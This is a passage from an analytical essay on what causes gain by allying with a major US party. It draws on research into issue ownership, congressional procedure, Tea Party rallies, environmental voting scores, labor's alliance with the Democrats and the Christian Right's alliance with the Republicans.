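The findings on laws and speeches are harder to reconcile. Epp and colleagues found little or no trace of ownership in congressional hearings, laws or the State of the Union address, although Green and Jennings found it most clearly in that address. Part of the difference probably comes from how each team counted laws. Epp and colleagues gave every law equal weight, so a minor act on health counted as much as the creation of Medicare. Egan counted only important laws, and Green and Jennings gave them more weight. The studies also defined ownership differently, since Epp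 and colleagues fixed each party's issues for the whole period while Green and Jennings updated the ranking after every election.

On balance, owning an issue seems to make a party modestly more likely to give it priority in major bills and speeches, but has very little effect on the budget as a whole. This is encouraging for advocates who need one landmark law, but less so for those who need their cause's share of federal spending to keep growing, unless they can get its program written into law as an automatic spending commitment.

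#### Pressure from the opposition in Denmark

Egan's argument depends on the owning party winning power, but parties can also put an issue on the agenda from opposition. Christoffer Green-Pedersen and Peter Mortensen showed this in their 2010 study, *Who Sets the Agenda and Who Responds to It in the Danish Parliament?* They analyzed parliamentary speeches and motions to see which parties raised which issues and which then had to respond.

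They describe a shared agenda of issues that every party has to address. An opposition party can keep returning to the issues that suit it and say little about the others. The government can't, because the public expects it to have an answer to every serious problem. If the opposition raises immigration week after week, ministers end up talking about it too. The government therefore responds to the shared agenda more than the opposition does, and the opposition has more influence over what is on it.

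A cause can thus gain attention while its party is out of power, which Egan's tests would not detect. But as Green and Jennings note, the Danish study covered what parties say in parliament and did not directly examine the resulting policies. The American minority party also has fewer tools for forcing an issue onto the agenda, particularly in the House, where the majority decides what comes to a vote.

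### From attention to law

A bill can fail at several stages between gaining a party's attention and becoming law, and a major party's adoption of a cause helps more at some of these stages than at others.

A demand usually enters a party's plans through its platform, the statement of positions that delegates adopt at the national convention, or through the list of bills that its leaders promise in a campaign. Adding a demand to the platform is fairly easy because a platform has no length limit. A legislator then has to introduce a bill, which the chamber's leaders refer to a committee. Most bills get no further. The majority party chairs every committee, and a chair who dislikes a bill can decline to act on it.

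In *Prioritized Interests*, Geoffrey Lorenz (2020) studied how committee chairs choose which bills to take up, using the positions that interest groups had taken on thousands of bills introduced between 2005 and 2014. Committees were more likely to take up a bill if its supporters represented many kinds of interest, such as business, labor and patients. Neither the number of supporting groups nor their campaign contributions made a clear difference.

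Lorenz's explanation is that a chair has limited time and doesn't want to waste it on a bill that will fail later. Support from groups that seldom agree suggests that the bill can attract votes from different kinds of legislators. But uncontroversial bills may both attract varied support and move easily, so adding one unlikely ally may not get a bill a hearing. Still, the result suggests that relying on a party carries a risk, because a bill backed only by groups already in the party's coalition may look less promising to a chair than one with fewer but more varied supporters.

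Once a bill leaves committee, the majority party's leaders in the House largely decide whether it reaches a vote and which amendments members may offer. The Senate majority leader has a similar say over the schedule but far less control over the outcome, because ending debate on most bills takes 60 of the 100 senators. Since 1979, only the Democrats have held 60 seats, counting allied independents, and only for a few months in 2009 and 2010. In nearly every year, then, an ordinary bill with supporters in only one party cannot pass, as labor unions have repeatedly found with bills to make organizing easier.

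The Senate can avoid the 60-vote rule for certain tax and spending bills by using budget reconciliation, which requires only a simple majority. But Congress can use this procedure only a few times in a term, and the rules exclude provisions whose effect on the budget is merely incidental to their purpose. Subsidies usually qualify, but most bans and licensing rules do not. In 2021 the Senate's rules adviser decided that a minimum wage increase could not be passed this way.

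The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 shows what an owned issue can gain from budget reconciliation. Democrats, who owned the environment as an issue, devoted a large part of their last reconciliation bill before losing the House to climate measures. Vice President Kamala Harris broke a 50–50 tie in the Senate, and no Republican in either chamber voted for the bill. Because Democrats needed all 50 of their senators, they had to accept new oil and gas leasing that Senator Joe Manchin of West Virginia wanted. Three years later, a Republican Congress used reconciliation to end or shorten many of the law's clean-energy tax credits.

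The House and Senate must pass identical text before a bill goes to the president. Two thirds of each chamber can override a veto, but this seldom happens. Presidents are unlikely to veto their own party's priorities, so the veto matters mainly under divided government.

Researchers disagree about how much divided government affects lawmaking overall. Mayhew found that important laws were about as likely to pass under it as under one-party control. Epp and colleagues review several later studies that challenged this. One found that potentially important bills failed much more often under divided government. Another found that unified governments passed more significant laws under most of the definitions of "significant" tested. Unified control should matter more than these averages suggest for a cause that one party has adopted, because the averages include bills that both parties wanted.

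### How often majority parties get what they want

In *The Limits of Party* (2020), James Curry and Frances Lee tracked the priorities that majority parties in Congress had announced since the 1980s. The parties got at least some of what they wanted on about half of them and nothing on the rest. The success rate did not rise over time, even though both parties became much more united and their leaders gained more control over the chambers.

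When a majority party did succeed, it usually had support from the minority party. Curry and Lee found that most new laws still passed with the votes of a large share of the minority party, typically more than half of its House members. Few laws passed over the opposition of most minority members in both chambers. To win minority votes, majority parties commonly gave up parts of their original plans.

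Even when one party controlled the House, the Senate and the White House, its internal disagreements blocked more of its priorities than the filibuster's 60-vote threshold did. Leaders may put a demand on the party's agenda because activists insist on it, then find that a dozen members from competitive districts won't vote for it.

These findings fit reasonably well with Egan's, since a party can give its own issues a better chance of being considered and still need the other party's votes to pass anything on them. But they make the rigidity Egan describes look more harmful to a cause, because activists who punish every compromise make it harder for the party to build the bipartisan majorities that most successful laws have had.

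### The chances as a product

The steps can be combined into a simple estimate. For a cause that depends on one party, the chance of getting its law in a given term is roughly

P(law) = P(party wins control) × P(cause reaches the top of its list) × P(bill passes) × P(law is signed)

Each probability after the first assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. The table applies this to two causes, one with strong support in one party and one with weaker support in both. All the numbers are invented for illustration.

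| Step | Cause inside one party | Cause with weaker support in both |
|---|---|---|
| A party with supporters of the cause wins control | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| The cause reaches the top of the governing party's list | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| The bill passes both chambers | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| The president signs it | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Chance of a law | 0.057 | 0.027 |

The cause adopted by a major party has about twice the chance of success of the one without a party, 5.7 percent against 2.7 percent. It has to wait for its party to win, and its bill is less likely to pass because few members of the other party vote for it. But it is ten times as likely to become a top legislative priority, which outweighs both disadvantages.

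The result would reverse if the cause with support in both parties had an 11 percent chance of reaching the top of the list instead of 5, or if the one-party bill's chance of passing fell from 30 percent to below 14. Whether this argument favors seeking adoption by a party depends on how much higher the cause would rise on that party's list and how many votes it would lose elsewhere.

Adoption also makes the outcome depend more on elections. Suppose the cause in the right-hand column moves into one party and ends up in the position of the cause on the left. Its chance of getting a law rises from 2.7 percent to about 14 percent if its new party wins control, and falls to roughly zero, at least for that term, if the party doesn't. Advocates who can wait might accept this, but those facing a deadline have more reason to worry about the 60 percent of cases in which their party doesn't win control.

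The estimate counts only new laws. Presidents can also act through federal agencies and appoint judges, and opponents of abortion won their largest victory through judicial appointments. The estimate also counts a weak law and a strong one as equal successes, although Curry and Lee's evidence suggests that the bills most likely to pass are those that already contain concessions.

Doubling any one of the four probabilities doubles the chance of a law, but some can grow much more than others. For a cause with a little support in both parties, the chance of reaching the top of the list could rise many times over, but the chance of passage could not even double. Once a cause is well established in one party, it has limited room to move up the list, so its best remaining opportunity is to win more votes for the bill, including some from the other party.

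## What votes a party home brings, in elections and in Congress

When a major party adopts a cause, citizens may vote for the party because of the issue, and legislators may vote for the cause's bills. Citizens' votes help the cause only indirectly, by putting more of the party's candidates into office and giving its leaders a reason to keep the cause's supporters happy. Legislators' votes can make law, but the cause may lose votes among the other party's legislators as it gains them in its own.

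### Voters who choose a party because of an issue

A party's reputation on an issue should matter most to people who care about that issue. Bélanger and Meguid (2005) tested this in *Issue Salience, Issue Ownership and Issue-Based Vote Choice*, using surveys from the 1997 and 2000 Canadian federal elections, in which five main parties competed. Respondents rated how important each issue was to them and later named the party they thought best at handling it. To limit the influence of party loyalty, Bélanger and Meguid excluded people who already identified with a party from the analysis of that party's vote.

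For each pairing of a party with an issue, the researchers tested whether thinking the party best on the issue made people more likely to vote for it. In 1997, they detected this effect in 15 of 25 pairings among people who considered the issue very important, and in 10 among people who considered it less important. In 2000, they detected it in 18 of 30 pairings among the first group and 9 among the second.

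Bélanger and Meguid conclude that ownership affects a voter's choice only when the voter thinks the issue is important. Their figures better support a weaker claim, that ownership affects such voters' choices more often. The difference can be small. In one of their examples, an Ontario voter wants to preserve social programs and thinks the Reform Party would do this best. The voter's chance of choosing Reform is 70.5 percent if the issue is less important to them and 72.1 percent if it is very important.

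Canadians disagreed about the goals on taxes, national unity and social programs, so Bélanger and Meguid accounted for whether voters shared the party's goal. Someone who opposes tax cuts has no reason to reward the party best able to deliver them. When a cause divides the public, owning the issue should win a party votes mainly among people who share the cause's goal and care a good deal about achieving it.

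A specific demand may even lead voters to disregard the party's reputation on an issue. Banda (2016), in *Issue Ownership, Issue Positions, and Candidate Assessment*, ran an experiment within a 2010 election survey. When people learned only which issue a candidate was talking about, they used the party that owned the issue as a clue to the candidate's views. When they also learned the candidate's position, they relied on that and ignored issue ownership.

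#### Partisans and independents

Most American voters already lean toward a party, so few are left for an issue to sway. In *Partisanship now trumps political parties' ownership of issues among voters*, Wright, Clifford and Simas (2022) describe an online experiment with 1,009 American adults in September 2019. Participants first rated how well each party would handle six issues. Democrats and Republicans each rated their own party higher on all six, but by a smaller margin on the issues the other party owned.

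The researchers then randomly assigned people to read headlines mostly about Republican-owned issues, such as terrorism and crime, or mostly about Democratic-owned ones, such as health care and the environment. Afterwards, participants chose between Donald Trump and each of four possible Democratic opponents, and between the parties in their own House district. Those who read mostly about Republican issues were somewhat more favorable to Republican candidates. But the difference was meaningful only among the 161 "pure" independents, who did not lean toward either party, and further analysis suggested that it appeared only among those who knew which party had the better reputation on which issues.

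Wright and colleagues call the overall effect modest. A subgroup of 161 gives only a rough estimate, and a few headlines are a weak substitute for a months-long campaign. The experiment also compared the two sets of headlines only with each other, so it cannot show which set moved people. Still, the result fits the conclusion of the published article, *The Limits of Issue Ownership in a Polarized Era*, that partisanship has narrowed the effect of ownership without erasing people's beliefs about it.

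Pure independents made up 16 percent of the sample. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 30 percent of them care strongly about an issue, and that 5 percent of those vote for a party because of its reputation on that issue. The party would gain about 0.24 percent of the electorate, or roughly 700 votes in a House race with 300,000 voters, which would decide only a very close race.

#### Judging conditions under the party in power

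Reputations may also affect how people think the country is doing. In *Governing Party Issue Ownership and How Citizens Assess Conditions* (2026), Warner asked whether Americans see better conditions on the issues that the governing party owns. This bias would be separate from the well-known tendency to see everything as better when one's own party is in power. Warner analyzed hundreds of Gallup results going back to 1956 and seven surveys about conditions in people's own states, where control of government varies more. Both analyses pointed toward this bias, although Warner calls the national results only suggestive.

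If the link is real, it could hurt a cause. People might worry less about the environment once Democrats take office, before the new government has acted, and public pressure would then ease just when the cause's own party could pass a law. Warner did not test this, and people could worry less without supporting a bill any less.

### What the Tea Party brought the Republicans

A movement can bring a party votes by organizing people as well as by improving the party's reputation. Researchers have measured this effect unusually well for the Tea Party, a conservative and libertarian movement that began in early 2009 in reaction to bank bailouts and stimulus spending.

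In *Do Political Protests Matter?* (2013), Madestam, Shoag and colleagues studied the Tea Party movement's first large national event, the rallies held on the income tax filing deadline, April 15, 2009. Between 440,000 and 810,000 people attended rallies in 542 counties.

Conservative places would have both larger rallies and more Republican votes, so comparing places by rally size alone would mislead. The researchers instead compared counties that had at least 0.1 inch of rain that day with drier ones, adjusting for region, population, demographics, past election results and the usual chance of rain in April. The comparison assumes that, after these adjustments, rain that day was unrelated to anything else that affected local politics. Consistent with this, the rainy and dry counties had voted similarly in 2008.

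Rain cut attendance roughly in half, by 0.082 percent of a county's population. The table shows how dry places differed from rainy ones afterwards.

| Outcome | Difference in dry places | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Republican House votes in 2010, as a share of county population | +1.04 points | 15.0% |
| Democratic House votes in 2010, as a share of county population | +0.14 points (n.s.) | 12.8% |
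| Republican share of the county's House vote | +1.55 points | 52.5% |
| Reported likelihood of voting in 2010 | +6.7 points | 70.1% |
| Representative's conservative rating in 2010, from 0 to 100 | +3.2 to +4.3 points | about 40 |
| Chance that a Democratic incumbent retired | +9.4 points | 4.7% |

Republicans gained votes without any detectable Democratic loss, which points more to higher turnout than to voters switching parties. Dividing the extra Republican votes by the extra protesters (1.04 / 0.082) gives between 12 and 13 votes per protester, with a wide margin of error (about 4 to 21).

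The figure of 12 votes per protester also assumes that rain affected votes only by keeping people away from rallies. Madestam and colleagues acknowledge that rain may also have made rallies less inspiring for those who came, or directly reduced news coverage. Either effect would make the figure too high, though the differences between dry and rainy places would still be valid. Their own national estimate of 3.2 to 5.8 million extra Republican votes works out to only about seven per protester.

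They also repeated the analysis with rain on 627 other April days between 1980 and 2008, when there were no such rallies. About 9 percent of those days gave an effect on the Republican vote at least as large, in either direction, as on the day of the rallies. For all the outcomes combined, the figure was 2.9 percent, so the overall pattern is more convincing than any single estimate. The retirement estimate is especially fragile, since only about 12 of the 256 Democratic incumbents retired. The method also does not work for every protest. For example, rain did not predict attendance at the Women's March in January 2017.

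The researchers think the rallies mattered because people met there and went on organizing. Counties where it stayed dry on the day of the rallies had about 13 percent more local Tea Party organizers in 2010 than counties where it rained, and the rallies' effect on legislators did not fade between 2009 and 2010. The Tea Party was not formally part of the Republican Party, so it won these votes without waiting for the party's leaders to adopt its demands.

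Tea Party rallies had a small effect on how sitting legislators voted. The American Conservative Union, an advocacy group, rated House members on 24 votes in 2010, and representatives whose districts had dry weather on rally day cast about one more conservative vote. On the group's 100-point scale, the average Republican scored about 85 points above the average Democrat, so replacing a Democrat with a Republican changed the rating at least 20 times as much as a dry rally day did. For a movement whose demands one party already favors, winning seats for that party can matter far more than persuading incumbents.

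### Environmental votes in Congress

Environmentalists have had a home in the Democratic Party for decades, and their record in Congress shows the benefits and drawbacks of having one. The League of Conservation Voters (LCV), an environmental group founded in 1970, scores every member of Congress from 0 to 100 based on how often they vote its way on bills it selects.

*Party Polarization on Environmental Issues* (Karol 2018) traces the League of Conservation Voters (LCV) scores of members of Congress from 1969 to 2016. At first most members had mixed records. Democrats scored higher on average, but many from the South and West voted against the LCV's positions, while a number of Republicans, mainly northeastern moderates, voted for them. The gap then widened gradually in both chambers. By 2015–2016 most Democrats were near the top of the scale and most Republicans were near the bottom.

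House Democrats averaged 94 on LCV's 2017 environmental scorecard and House Republicans averaged 5, according to Mother Jones' *Congress Just Got a Whole Lot of F's on Their Environmental Report Card* (2018). In the Senate, Democrats averaged 93 and Republicans 1. Cama (2024) reported in *Gap widens between Dems, GOP in new green scorecard* that 129 House Republicans scored zero in 2023. In LCV's *National Environmental Scorecard 2025*, House Democratic leaders averaged 99 and House Republican leaders 0.

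The scores exaggerate the disagreement somewhat. LCV normally leaves out environmental measures that everyone agrees on, and its 2025 list included votes on judicial nominees and a voter registration bill. The scores also depend on which bills the majority party chooses, so a change from one year to the next may reflect a different agenda. But these problems cannot easily explain a gap that grew over four decades.

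#### Why the parties moved apart

Part of the change came from geography. Southerners made up 16 percent of congressional Republicans in 1971–1972 and 45 percent in 2015–2016, while their share of congressional Democrats fell by half. Republicans also came to represent more areas that depended on mining, energy and farming.

Karol tested this explanation by looking at states with one senator from each party. These senators answer to the same voters, so if geography explained the divide, they should have stayed fairly close together. Instead, the gap between them was about as wide as in the Senate as a whole, and wider in a few Congresses.

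Karol's explanation is that interest groups joined the party coalitions. Environmentalists' demands conflicted with those of business and farm lobbies that already had ties to Republicans, so Democrats could take up the environmental cause more easily. In 1976 the LCV called Jimmy Carter "outstanding" and President Gerald Ford "hopeless" but endorsed neither. It endorsed Carter in 1980, after Ronald Reagan sided with western opponents of federal land rules, and has endorsed every Democratic presidential nominee since.

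The alliance also changed the environmental groups. *Red, Green, and Blue* (Karol 2019) describes how their need to cooperate with other Democratic groups led them to embrace immigration reform, side with unions on trade and join fights over judicial nominations. These steps made sense within the coalition, but they probably also gave Republicans more reasons to distrust the environmental groups.

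Legislators' personal views came to matter less. In the early 1970s, members of Congress who were younger, better educated or female were more likely to support environmental bills. These traits still predict environmental views among voters, but by 2016 most of them no longer predicted votes in Congress. Karol cautiously suggests that some members now set their own views aside for the sake of their party's allies. If so, a cause with a party home gains the votes of members who care little about it, but loses the votes of some in the other party who privately support it.

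General polarization also contributed, since the parties moved apart on most issues in these years. Comparing senators from the same state rules out geography as the main cause, but it cannot show how far Republicans would have moved if environmentalists had stayed neutral.

#### What the lost Republican votes were worth

Environmentalism won some of its biggest victories before it had a party home. Richard Nixon, a Republican, signed the National Environmental Policy Act and the Endangered Species Act and proposed the Environmental Protection Agency, and these reforms had massive support in Congress. Bipartisan goodwill does not fully explain these victories, since the public was also newly alarmed about pollution.

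Republican votes still mattered to environmentalists in 2005, when the party controlled Congress and the White House. Its leaders tried to open the Arctic National Wildlife Refuge in Alaska to oil drilling through a budget bill that could pass without Democratic votes. Twenty-five House Republicans withheld their support until the leaders dropped the plan. In 2017 the leaders tried again with a tax bill. Only 12 House Republicans objected, and Congress opened the refuge to drilling.

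A simple calculation can weigh the votes a cause gains in one party against those it loses in the other. If a party's members vote for environmental bills 94 percent of the time, a typical bill gets 0.94 votes for each seat the party holds. In the House in 2017, Democrats averaged 94 percent and Republicans 5 percent. For comparison, suppose Democrats averaged 60 percent and Republicans 40 percent before the parties moved apart. These earlier figures are invented. The table applies both pairs of averages to the seats each party won in 2016 and in 2018.

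| Expected votes for a typical environmental bill | 194 Democrats, 241 Republicans | 235 Democrats, 200 Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Before (averages of 60 and 40) | 212.8 | 221.0 |
| After (averages of 94 and 5) | 194.4 | 230.9 |
| Net change | −18.4 | +9.9 |

With these numbers, the cause gains more votes than it loses only when Democrats hold at least 221 of the 435 seats. A bill needs 218 votes to pass if everyone votes. In the Democratic House the bill would have passed anyway, so the ten extra votes only protect it against defections. In the Republican House it is about five votes short before adoption, a gap that a good lobbying campaign might close, and about 24 short after it.

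The net change depends heavily on the starting averages. If Democrats had started at 55 and Republicans at 30, the cause would have gained votes under both seat divisions. It is more certain that the cause came to depend more on elections. The two divisions differ by 41 Democratic seats, which changes the bill's support by about 8 votes when the gap between the parties is 20 points and by about 36 when it is 89.

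Committee control adds to this dependence. In 2025 the Republican chairs of the House committees that LCV listed had an average LCV score of 1, while the senior Democrats on those committees averaged 98. When the majority changes, so do nearly all the people who decide whether an environmental bill gets a hearing.

Even a little support from the other party helps in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes. In 2016, Senate Democrats voted for the environmental position 96 percent of the time on average, and Republicans 14 percent, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Partisan Divide in Congress Wider Than Ever on Environmental Issues*. At those rates, a typical environmental bill would reach 60 votes with 57 Democratic senators. At the 2017 averages of 93 and 1 percent, it would need 65 Democrats.

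Winning back the other party's votes takes more than getting its members to express concern. By February 2018, 36 House Republicans had joined the Climate Solutions Caucus, a bipartisan group that supports at least some action on climate change. Karol found that their median LCV score for 2017 was 9, and that only one had voted with the LCV at least half the time. Of the 34 caucus Republicans he counted for the 2017 tax vote, 28 supported the bill, which opened the Arctic refuge to drilling.

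## How movements ally with parties, and what labor and the Christian Right obtained

Environmentalists joined the Democratic coalition over several decades. Two other movements joined parties much faster. Organized labor joined the Democrats in the 1930s, and the Christian Right, a movement of conservative and mostly evangelical Christians, joined the Republicans around 1980. These two alliances are the main cases in Daniel Schlozman's *When Movements Anchor Parties* (2015), a study of why parties let some movements in and keep others out.

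Schlozman calls a movement with a lasting place in a party an anchoring group. It gives up its independence to support one major party, and in return gains a say in what that party stands for. An ordinary pressure group works with both parties. In *How to Take Over a Political Party*, an interview with Engler and Engler, Schlozman cited the pharmaceutical industry, which cares about little beyond its profits and will deal with whoever holds office.

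### What a movement offers and when a party accepts

A movement has to offer a party votes, or the money, volunteer time and personal networks that bring in votes. Networks are probably the hardest for a party to build on its own. Unions and churches already bring people together, and their leaders can vouch for a candidate to members who distrust politicians.

In 1936, John L. Lewis of the United Mine Workers and other union leaders formed Labor's Non-Partisan League to re-elect President Franklin Roosevelt. Unions supplied about a tenth of the Democrats' campaign money that year, according to the Scholars Strategy Network's *The Alliance of U.S. Labor Unions and the Democratic Party*. By 1943 the unions had a permanent political organization that also worked in congressional and local races.

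Before the 1970s, most evangelicals voted Democratic or didn't vote. *Rallying Force* (Milkis, Tichenor and Blessing 2013) cites a study of 100 heavily evangelical counties, 58 of which voted for Jimmy Carter in 1976 and only 16 in 1980. Carter lost ground across the country that year, so the Christian Right can't explain the whole change. But many Republicans, including Ronald Reagan, believed the movement had helped them win, and in Schlozman's account the party's belief is what matters.

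A movement's sympathizers within a party are easy to persuade, but Schlozman argues that the party's pragmatists make the decision. They consider whether the party can keep winning majorities if it includes the movement, and whether another route to a majority would require fewer concessions. They will refuse a movement that endangers their seats or their donors. Movement moderates may therefore have to break with their radicals. In the late 1940s the Congress of Industrial Organizations (CIO), the federation of industrial unions that Lewis had founded, expelled its Communist-led unions and lost some of its most dedicated organizers.

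The bargain also needs brokers, people in the middle ranks who know both the party and the movement well. They explain to each side what the other can deliver and look for candidates both can accept. Sidney Hillman, the head of a clothing workers' union, did this for labor, and Paul Weyrich, a conservative organizer in Washington, did it for the Christian Right.

An anchoring group influences more than the laws its party passes. Its people get government jobs, and it can help keep newcomers with incompatible demands out of the coalition. It may even get a veto over nominees. In 1944 Republicans claimed that Roosevelt had told his party chairman to "clear it with Sidney" before choosing a running mate. Roosevelt's actual words are uncertain, but Schlozman finds fairly good evidence that Sidney Hillman blocked James Byrnes, a conservative from South Carolina.

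### Movements that could not get in or stay in

Schlozman compares these alliances with three failures. The abolitionists gained a place in the Republican Party but lost it as Reconstruction, the federal effort to remake the South after the Civil War, fell apart. The Populists of the 1890s never secured a place in a major party. Opponents of the Vietnam War reached high positions in the Democratic Party, but they brought no organized movement with them, and some later supported military interventions. A cause needs an organization that can reward and punish politicians, even when those politicians include its former activists.

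Including failures makes the comparison more convincing than two success stories would be, but the cases differ in other ways. The antiwar movement wanted to change military policy, which is unusually hard for any movement to influence, according to a review by Amenta, Caren and colleagues (2010), *The Political Consequences of Social Movements*. The theory is also easier to apply in hindsight than in advance, because whenever a party turns a movement away, one can conclude that its pragmatists saw too little to gain. A test would have to measure the pragmatists' expectations before they decided.

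### Parties as coalitions of groups

Schlozman describes a bargain between a movement and a party. In *A Theory of Political Parties*, Bawn, Cohen and colleagues (2012) argue that the party is itself little more than a coalition of such groups, which they call "policy demanders". Each group wants something most voters don't care about, so the groups agree on a joint program and work together to nominate candidates who will carry it out.

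Nominations matter so much because lobbying is unreliable. A group can see how a legislator votes, but it can't easily see whether the legislator worked privately to build support for a bill. Putting a genuine believer in office is safer. Groups can do this through nominations because aspiring candidates need help and aren't secure enough to refuse a group's terms, and because few voters pay attention to primaries.

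Voters' inattention also lets a party hold positions that most voters would reject. Bawn and colleagues use the term "electoral blind spot" for the range of positions that voters can't tell apart. After the 2000 presidential election, only 54 percent of voters correctly said that George W. Bush wanted tighter limits on abortion than Al Gore did.

The best evidence for the blind spot comes from how television markets overlap with congressional districts. Local news covers a representative closely when the district coincides with a market, but gives each representative little coverage when many districts share one. Researchers scored each district by dividing the number of media markets it falls into by the number of districts those markets cover. A district that shares one market with nine others scores 0.1, and the average score was 0.17.

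In an ordinary midterm election, representatives with extreme voting records ran little risk of losing in any district. In 1994, a bad year for Democrats, the most liberal Democrats ran a high risk in districts with high scores. Voters apparently punish extreme positions when they are paying attention and have the information. An unpopular demand may therefore be safe inside a party for years and become a liability when the public notices it.

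In a review, McCarty and Schickler (2018) object that this theory neglects what officeholders, voters and formal party organizations do for themselves. The objection seems right for abortion. Activists defeated some Republicans in primaries, but other Republicans changed sides to keep their careers. George H. W. Bush dropped his support for abortion rights when he joined Reagan's ticket in 1980.

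Changes of this kind are central to *Party Position Change in American Politics* (2009), in which Karol finds that incumbents who change their own positions account for far more of a party's movement than earlier researchers had thought. Politicians in this account are managers of coalitions, and they change position in three situations:

- A group already in the coalition changes its mind. When unions turned against free trade, for example, most Democrats eventually followed.
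- A new group joins the coalition, as opponents of abortion and of gun control joined the Republicans.
- No organized group cares much about the issue, so leaders can experiment to win votes. Positions adopted in this way are less stable, because nobody punishes leaders for abandoning them.

A group already in the coalition can also keep a demand off the party's agenda. In 1947 the Republican Speaker of the House, Joe Martin, said that his party would not pass a bill against job discrimination because its industrialist donors would stop giving if it did. Bawn and colleagues cite this as a case where a party put a core group ahead of a possible gain in votes.

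Civil rights advocates entered the Democratic Party partly through labor. In the 1940s, the congressional Democrats who most supported civil rights tended to represent districts with many union members rather than districts with many Black voters. A cause may not need a large following if a group already in the party sponsors it.

### What labor obtained from the Democrats

Unions had tried a looser arrangement before the New Deal. In 1908 and 1916 the American Federation of Labor backed Democratic presidential candidates in return for promises to limit injunctions, the court orders that employers used to stop strikes. Democrats passed a law in 1914 that was meant to keep this promise, but the courts read it narrowly. Congress restricted injunctions in 1932 with a bill sponsored by two Republicans. It passed the Senate 75–5 and the House 363–13, and President Herbert Hoover, also a Republican,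 signed it.

Labor's greatest gain, the National Labor Relations Act, or Wagner Act, also came before the alliance. It gave most private-sector workers a legal right to bargain collectively through unions and created a federal board to enforce that right. The Senate passed it 63–12 on May 16, 1935, the House passed it by voice vote on June 19, and Roosevelt signed it on July 5. Labor's Non-Partisan League was founded the next year.

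The Wagner Act of 1935 can't have been repayment for labor's help in the 1936 campaign. Its sponsor, Senator Robert Wagner of New York, was a loyal Democrat, and the party may have hoped for labor's support in return. But a wave of strikes in 1934 and large Democratic majorities in Congress were already making such a law more likely. Roosevelt endorsed the bill only after the Senate had passed it.

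The law did much to make the alliance possible. Union membership grew from under 4 million in 1935 to about 14 million in 1945, helped by wartime hiring, and unions became more valuable to the Democrats as they grew. Hertel-Fernandez (2022) describes the general pattern, in which collective action can win policies that then give organized labor more power.

In 1938, labor obtained a national minimum wage and limits on working hours. It later spent much of its effort trying to undo the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, which restricted union organizing and let states ban contracts that require workers to join or pay a union. Congress enacted the law over President Harry Truman's veto, by 331–83 in the House and 68–25 in the Senate.

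On those two votes, 126 Democrats across both chambers voted to override the veto and 93 voted to sustain it, so only 42 percent of those voting took labor's side. Southern Democrats feared that unions of Black and white workers would threaten segregation. The party promised in its 1948 platform to repeal the law, but a Democratic Congress failed to do so in 1949.

Later bills to strengthen unions usually passed the House and then failed in the Senate. The table gives the largest Senate vote to end debate on each bill. The seat counts from 2007 on include allied independents.

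| Bill | House vote | Best Senate vote to end debate | Votes needed | Democratic senators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End states' power to ban compulsory union contracts, 1965–66 | 221–203 (July 28, 1965) | 51–48 (February 8, 1966) | 66 | 68 |
| Speed up union elections and raise penalties on employers, 1977–78 | 257–163 (October 6, 1977) | 58–41 (June 14, 1978) | 60 | 61 |
| Ban the permanent replacement of strikers, 1993–94 | 239–190 (June 15, 1993) | 53–47 (July 12, 1994) | 60 | 56 |
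| Let workers form unions by signing cards, 2007 | 241–185 (March 1, 2007) | 51–48 (June 26, 2007) | 60 | 51 |
| The same proposal, 2009–10 | no vote | no vote | 60 | up to 60 |
| Protecting the Right to Organize Act, 2021 | 225–206 (March 9, 2021) | no vote | 60 | 50 |

Labor came closest to passing the bill in 1978, when it fell two votes short of ending debate in the Senate. Democrats had enough senators to pass the bill without any Republicans, but some Democrats, mostly southerners, voted against it.

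By 2021 the party was much more united, and only one House Democrat voted against the bill. But with 50 senators the Democrats could not overcome a filibuster, and three of the 50 had not cosponsored the Senate version. Over seven decades labor had gained the support of nearly the whole party, but not the law it wanted. Senate rules explain much of this failure, though an alliance that included more Republicans might have passed a weaker law.

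These failures mattered more as unions shrank. The share of American workers in unions fell from more than 30 percent in the 1960s to less than 10 percent, and unions' share of donations in congressional races fell from about 8 percent in the 1990s to about 2 percent, according to the Center for Working-Class Politics' *Where Are All the Left Populists?* (2026). Lack of interest among workers doesn't seem to fully explain the decline, since 53 percent of nonunion employees said they would favor a union in a 2005 survey cited by the Scholars Strategy Network.

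The alliance still brought labor other benefits. Democratic presidents appointed friendlier members to the board that enforces the Wagner Act, although Republican appointees often reversed those members' decisions. Unions also helped pass Medicare in 1965. In March 2021 Democrats rescued failing union pension plans, at an estimated cost of $86 billion, through budget reconciliation, a procedure that labor could not use to change the rules for organizing.

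### What opponents of abortion obtained from the Republicans

In surveys from the 1970s, Republicans favored fewer restrictions on abortion than Democrats did, so the Republican Party was not an obvious ally for opponents of abortion. After the Supreme Court established a constitutional right to abortion in *Roe v. Wade* in 1973, opponents organized against it in both parties. They won their first large national victory in 1976, when a Democratic Congress passed the Hyde Amendment, which barred most federal funding of abortions.

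The 1976 Republican platform supported people seeking a constitutional amendment against abortion. The 1980 platform endorsed such an amendment outright and promised judges who respected "the sanctity of innocent human life". It also dropped the party's support for the Equal Rights Amendment, a proposed constitutional guarantee of equal rights for women. That August, Reagan told about 15,000 people at a meeting of conservative evangelicals that he knew they couldn't endorse him but that he endorsed them.

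#### Access under Reagan

Once in office, Reagan gave the movement jobs and access to the White House. A senior post in the Department of Education went to Robert Billings, a former director of the Moral Majority, the best-known Christian Right group. Reagan also restricted federal money for family planning organizations that discussed abortion with patients. President Bill Clinton reversed that policy within days of taking office in 1993.

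The movement got much less from Congress, even though Republicans controlled the Senate. In 1982 Senator Jesse Helms proposed a permanent ban on federal funding of abortion, with language inviting the Supreme Court to reconsider *Roe*. Reagan supported it, but Robert Packwood, a Republican, led a filibuster against it. The Senate set the proposal aside by a vote of 47–46 on September 15. On June 28, 1983, a constitutional amendment to overturn *Roe* got 49 votes in the Senate, 18 short of the two-thirds it needed.

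Milkis and colleagues found a memo in which Elizabeth Dole, a senior White House aide, advised that Reagan should do enough to win the vote on the Helms proposal but in the least visible way possible, because open support would lose him women's votes. Reagan's aides gave priority to the economy and defense. Christian Right leaders mostly accepted this and campaigned for his tax plans and foreign policy.

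Weyrich complained that the Christian Right had put its own agenda aside for "meaningless access". Milkis and colleagues likewise conclude that the movement accepted a form of co-optation that may have frustrated some of its most important aims. That was a reasonable judgment in 2013, but the alliance's largest result came in 2022, when the Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade.

#### Judges

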